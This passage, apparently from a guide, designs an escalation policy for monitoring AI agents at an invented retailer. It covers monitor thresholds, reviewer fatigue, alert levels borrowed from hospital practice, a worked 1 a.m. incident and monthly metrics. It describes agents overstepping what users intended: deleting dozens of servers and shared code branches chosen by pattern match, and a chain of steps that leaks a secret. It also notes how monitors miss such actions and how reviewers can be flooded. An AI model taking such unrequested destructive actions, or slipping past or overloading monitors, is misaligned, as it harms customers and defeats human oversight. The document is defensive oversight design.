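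Detailed records of how people work can become a form of surveillance, and reviewers may start leaving evidence open on their screens to look diligent. A company can limit this by using the records only to investigate serious misses and to study the workload of whole teams. Because the company has an interest in the outcome of any investigation, it shouldn't be the only party with access to the records. ISO 15189 requires laboratories to make records at the time of the work and to keep the original whenever someone amends an entry. If reviewers can also see the original records, the company will find it harder to cite a reviewer's two-second approval of one alert while leaving out that reviewer's 239 other alerts.

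## A worked escalation policy for a group of agents

This example uses an invented online retailer whose agents maintain its software, update customer records and manage its servers. The agents take 10,000 actions a day, 20 of them dangerous. All the company's numbers are illustrative, and a real team would take them from its own logs.

A monitor scores each action before it runs. If the score exceeds a threshold, separate software holds the action and alerts a reviewer, who allows or refuses it. A dangerous action can still run if the monitor doesn't flag it or if the reviewer allows it.

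### Comparing two monitor settings

The company can run its monitor at a sensitive setting, which flags 90% of dangerous actions and 2% of harmless ones, or at a strict setting, which flags 75% and 0.3%.

| Each day | Sensitive | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions flagged | 0.90 × 20 = 18 | 0.75 × 20 = 15 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 0.02 × 9,980 ≈ 200 | 0.003 × 9,980 ≈ 30 |
| Alerts | 218 | 45 |
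| Positive predictive value | 18 / 218 ≈ 8% | 15 / 45 ≈ 33% |

With a perfect reviewer, two dangers a day would get through at the sensitive setting and five at the strict one. Suppose instead that one person reads every alert and tires like Turan's reviewer with a capacity of 25. After 25 alerts, that reviewer's chance of catching a danger falls by two percentage points with each further alert, down to 20%. If the dangers are spread evenly through the day, the number stopped is the number flagged multiplied by the reviewer's average chance of catching one.

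At the strict setting, the last 20 of the 45 alerts have chances falling from 98% to 60%, an average of 79%:

(25 × 1 + 20 × 0.79) / 45 ≈ 0.907, and 15 × 0.907 ≈ 13.6 dangers stopped

At the sensitive setting, 40 alerts have chances falling from 98% to 20%, an average of 59%, and the last 153 stay at 20%:

(25 × 1 + 40 × 0.59 + 153 × 0.20) / 218 ≈ 0.363, and 18 × 0.363 ≈ 6.5 dangers stopped

The strict setting stops twice as many dangers, although the monitor flags three fewer of them. Real error rates can produce a similar gap. At the rates Anthropic measured for the two versions of its automatic checker, this company would get about 867 alerts a day from the fast version and 57 from the slower one. A reviewer who tires in the same way would stop about 4.5 dangers with the fast version and 13.5 with the slower one.

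The result changes if the company hires more reviewers and divides the alerts equally among them.

| Reviewers | Dangers stopped, sensitive | Dangers stopped, strict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 16.5 | 15.0 |
| 9 | 18.0 | 15.0 |

The sensitive setting does as well as the alternative with four reviewers and better with five or more. With nine, no reviewer reads more than 25 alerts, and the company stops every danger that the monitor flags.

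Nine reviewers may still not be worthwhile. They read 173 more alerts a day than under the strict setting and stop three more dangers, so each extra alert has about a 1.7% chance of being real. Under the threshold rule, if a miss is 50 times as bad as an alert, an alert is worth sending only if its chance of being real is above 2%. The extra alerts fall just short of that, but they would be worth sending if a miss were 60 times as bad.

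The order in which people read the alerts also matters. Suppose the sensitive setting flags everything the strict one does, and a single reviewer reads those 45 higher-scoring alerts first. The reviewer stops 13.6 dangers in those 45 alerts and about 0.7 in the other 173, for a total of 14.3, slightly more than at the strict setting. So the sensitive setting does badly with one reviewer mainly because the dangers are scattered among false alarms. But sorting works only for alerts that can wait in a queue, and stopping less than one more danger doesn't justify reading another 173 alerts.

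All these figures assume a reviewer who starts out perfect. If the retailer's reviewer did only as well as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, catching 17% of dangers in the first 50 alerts and 5% after that, the strict setting would stop about 2.6 dangers a day and the sensitive one about 1.4. The strict setting would still stop more, but most dangers would get through under either. Dedicated reviewers with proper evidence would probably do better, but the company should check this with planted test requests before relying on the table above.

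The retailer chooses the strict setting, with two reviewers working 12-hour shifts and each reading about 23 alerts a day. This choice rests on modelling, and the monitor still misses five dangerous actions a day, so the company doesn't rely on a score for the worst actions. Anthropic's checker is designed never to approve a category of actions called "hard denies", such as sending a user's secrets to an outside service. The retailer adds deleting the only copy of a backup and switching off the monitor. Which actions belong on the list is a matter of judgement.

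Some dangers also come from a series of steps that each look harmless. In Turan's example, an agent reads a secret, writes it to a file and then publishes the file. The retailer's monitor therefore needs the earlier steps as input when it scores the last one.

### The policy in full

The retailer sorts its alerts into three levels. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston does the same for X-rays and scans, with limits of 60 minutes, three hours and three days for telling the patient's doctor. According to Radiology Business' *Fail-safe*, compliance with the hospital's policy rose from 30% in February 2006 to almost 95% in 2010. During those years managers also audited reports and the hospital introduced new alerting software, so the rise can't be credited to the levels alone.

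People don't always agree on which level applies. *The rules of actionable reporting* (McCoubrie, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists' categories for findings that need a response within minutes, hours or days led to disagreement in 19% of cases. In the same study, 46% of emergency reports qualified for one of the three categories and would have carried an alert. The retailer tries to limit both problems by defining its levels by the time left before harm begins, and by alerting only on what the strict setting flags.

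Levels can also work for information less exact than a blood test. *Managing Critical Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Oncology Settings* (Strachna, Asan and Stetson, 2022) describes a New York cancer centre that used them for patients' own reports of their symptoms. Staff copied 57% of red alerts, the most severe, into the patient's record, compared with 28% of alerts with no colour. That suggests the staff agreed with the rankings, though the colour itself may have influenced what they copied.

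In the policy below, the last column shows what supports each choice.

| | Immediate | Same day | This week | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious harm has begun or could begin within two hours | Harm could begin within a day, or the hold is delaying important work | Nothing is getting worse, but someone must judge what the agent did | Hospital evidence for having levels, judgement for the cut-offs |
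| Check | One minute at most, with the action on hold | Ten minutes at most, by a second model | Software collects the full log | Hospital evidence against slow checks, judgement for the limits |
| Recipient | Reviewer on shift, by telephone | Reviewer on shift, in a queue | A named reviewer, by ticket | Hospital evidence for choosing someone who can act, judgement for the channels |
| Response time | 10 minutes, with a reminder after 7 | 3 hours | 3 days | Hospital practice, judgement that it suits agents |
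| Fallback | Duty engineer for the affected system, then the head of operations, 10 minutes each | Duty engineer | Head of operations | Hospital evidence for a ladder, modelling for keeping its members independent |
| Default after a timeout | The action stays on hold, the agent stays paused, and software makes any repair approved in advance | Software refuses the action and tells the agent that nobody reviewed it | The agent loses the permission involved until someone reviews the case | Judgement |
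| Evidence that closes the alert | A software test shows that the danger has gone | A test shows that an approved action worked or that a refused one never ran | A reviewer's written finding, and a test of any changed permissions | Hospital evidence that acknowledgement isn't enough, judgement for the tests |

If serious harm has already begun, or is less than 30 minutes away, the software calls all three people on the ladder at once and names the reviewer as the owner.

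The 10-minute limit and the reminder come from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where software sent critical results to doctors' pagers. A doctor who hadn't responded after seven minutes got a reminder, and after ten minutes the hospital's telephone operators took over. In a podcast interview, *Implementation of a Closed-Loop Reporting System for Critical Values and Clinical Communication*, Shultz (2010) reports that doctors acknowledged 95% of these results, in a median time of under three minutes. Shultz thinks the reminder helped a lot, but Vanderbilt also made it easier to respond from the software doctors used to order drugs, and nobody tested the two changes separately.

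Each patient at Vanderbilt had a pager number that always reached whoever was covering that patient. Shultz says Vanderbilt's system would not have worked without these numbers. The retailer needs an equally current duty list for every server and database.

Nurses at Vanderbilt felt left out when they no longer had to pass on results, because they used to nudge doctors who were slow to act. The hospital had expected them to be glad of the change, but it began sending them copies that needed no reply. The retailer sends the duty engineer a copy of each Immediate alert for the same reason.

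The checks are short because of the laboratory evidence on repeat testing. *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of Croatian national recommendations, warns against waiting for a retest for the same reason. For Same day alerts, the second model sees the user's instructions and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic designed its checker this way so that an agent's explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The retailer's second model may therefore move an alert to a less urgent level, but it can't close one.

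The policy's defaults have the least supporting evidence. When no user is present, Anthropic's software ends the agent's process after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. That is safe for a programming task that someone can restart, but the retailer's agents may be halfway through changing live records, so the retailer pauses them instead.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers should not benefit when an action is approved, and that companies should remove output targets that discourage careful reading. The retailer follows both recommendations on judgement alone.

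The policy also needs a rule for days with unusually many alerts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can become overloaded long before any particular failure reveals it, so software has to count the alerts. In the fatigue model, reliability falls slowly at first, and a reviewer with 35 alerts a day still catches 97% of the dangers. The retailer therefore sets its limit at 35 per reviewer, or 70 a day for two. If alerts arrived independently at an average of 45 a day, chance alone would produce more than 70 on fewer than one day in 1,000. A day above the limit therefore probably means that an agent is faulty or that somebody is flooding the reviewers on purpose.

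Blycha and colleagues propose responding to a flood of escalations by either narrowing what the agents may do or requiring a second person to approve each request. Narrowing suits the retailer better, because a second approver doubles the reading when people already have too much. The retailer's software pauses the agent producing the most alerts and combines that agent's alerts into one.

### An unanswered call at 1:13 a.m.

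On Friday afternoon, an engineer asks an agent to delete the old test servers. At 1:05 a.m. on Saturday, the agent searches for servers with "old" in their names and deletes six. The monitor scores this as routine and raises no alert. At 1:12, the agent issues a command to delete 48 more, and the monitor flags it.

Anthropic describes a similar case, adapted from its own incident log. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate versions of a program's code. The agent used a pattern match to select branches on the shared server and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on one computer.

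The retailer's software holds the deletion order, pauses the agent, and spends a minute comparing the list with traffic records. Nine of the 48 servers have handled customers' orders in the past hour. One of the six servers already deleted printed address labels for the warehouse, where packing starts at 3 a.m. Holding the deletion order protects the 48 servers, but the warehouse will need address labels in less than two hours, so the alert is Immediate.

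At 1:13 the software looks up the reviewer on shift and phones them. The message asks for a decision by 1:23 on whether to refuse the deletion and restore the six servers. It gives the packing time, links to the traffic records, and explains what the software will do if nobody answers. The duty engineer gets a copy marked "for information".

The reviewer doesn't pick up the call or reply to a reminder at 1:20. Laboratory technicians at the hospital in *Push notifications for critical labs results* had the same problem, and they often attributed late notifications to calling the wrong clinician or never getting a call back.

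At 1:23 the software telephones the duty engineer, who answers at 1:25 and accepts the alert. The engineer is now its named owner, and the reviewer gets a phone message saying so. Vanderbilt had to add a similar instant notice because its operators were chasing doctors who were confirming the result at that moment.

The engineer fills in a short form about which servers the order affects and whether anyone could undo it, refuses the deletion, and starts restoring the six servers. All six are running by 1:50, but the alert stays open because its closing condition includes printing a test label. The test fails because one server has come back without its printer settings. If the alert had closed at 1:50, the engineer would have gone back to bed and the warehouse would have opened without labels. The engineer fixes the settings, and a label prints at 2:06. By then the software has also confirmed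 that the deletion order is cancelled and that the agent can no longer delete servers, so the alert closes.

If the engineer had not answered, the software would have tried the head of operations at 1:33. At 1:43 it would have restored the six servers itself from saved copies, a default repair that the company had approved in advance. This repair can limit the damage, but a person has to fix the printer, so the test label would still have failed. The alert would have stayed open, and the software would have kept calling all three people.

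On Monday two new alerts go out at the "This week" level, one about why the monitor missed the first six deletions and the other about why the reviewer didn't answer. The cause of the second turns out to be a flat battery, so the company puts a landline in the review room.

### Measures to report each month

| Measure | What the company counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time to response | Minutes from the monitor's flag until a person accepts the alert, by level and by team, including alerts that nobody accepted | Hospital evidence |
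| Share closed by verified action | Alerts that met their closing condition by the deadline, divided by all alerts | Hospital evidence that acknowledgement isn't enough, judgement for the deadline |
| Positive predictive value | The share of a random sample of alerts that an independent second reader judges dangerous | Modelling |
| Misses found by sampling | Dangerous actions among 20 a day that raised no alert | Hospital evidence for sampling, modelling for the sample size |

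The retailer should report slow responses as well as the median response time. In a study by He and colleagues at their Chinese hospital, staff acknowledged critical results in a median of 35 seconds, but 5.4% of results had no acknowledgement within 15 minutes, rising to 9.5% in the emergency department, and 1% took more than an hour. The study included only records with an acknowledgement time, so it would have missed any result that nobody ever acknowledged. The retailer should count alerts that are never acknowledged as failures.

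The company must also decide when to start the clock. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Postanalytics*, also from Croatia, allows 30 minutes from the release of the laboratory report. On Saturday morning, the retailer took 13 minutes from the monitor's flag to the engineer's acceptance. Starting the clock at the successful call would reduce the recorded time to two minutes and leave out the delay caused by the flat battery.

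The server alert counts toward the share of alerts closed by verified action because the test label printed before 3 a.m. A hospital can verify action in a similar way by connecting its records. Shultz explains that Vanderbilt's software could check the ordering system to see whether a doctor had changed a drug after a critical result, and then check whether a nurse had given the new dose.

Measuring the monitor's positive predictive value requires a second reader, because a tired reviewer misses real alerts and makes the monitor look worse than it is. At the sensitive setting with one reviewer, 18 of the 218 alerts are real, or 8%. But the reviewer recognises only 6.5 of them, so the company's log would show 3%. A manager who believed the log might raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, even though some of the alerts logged as false were real dangers that the reviewer had allowed.

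Sampling can uncover misses that nobody suspects. *Semiautomated System for Nonurgent, Clinically Significant Pathology Results* (2018) describes a community hospital that adopted the Boston alerting software for biopsies. All four pathologists said it had improved their work. Researchers then used a program to find reports that mentioned cancer, and read a random sample of them. The sample included 103 new cancers, and the pathologists had sent alerts for only 15. The patients' doctors had still acknowledged 86% of the 103 within the 15 days allowed, so most weren't overlooked. Some of the alerts were missing because a local rule required them only for unexpected cancers.

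The retailer can copy this method by using the sensitive setting as its search program. Each day, an engineer who isn't on review duty reads 10 of the 173 actions that only the sensitive setting would have flagged, and 10 of the roughly 9,800 that neither setting would have flagged. If the monitor performs as assumed, each day's 173 include three dangerous actions, and the engineer will find about five a month, which is enough for the retailer to notice if the monitor gets much worse.

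The other 9,800 actions contain the day's remaining two dangers, and if the engineer reads 10 of these actions at random each day, she will find a danger about once every 16 months. Even if she found none in a year, there could still be as many as eight dangers a day. The retailer therefore also has to count the dangers that customers and staff report, and trace each one back to the action that caused it.
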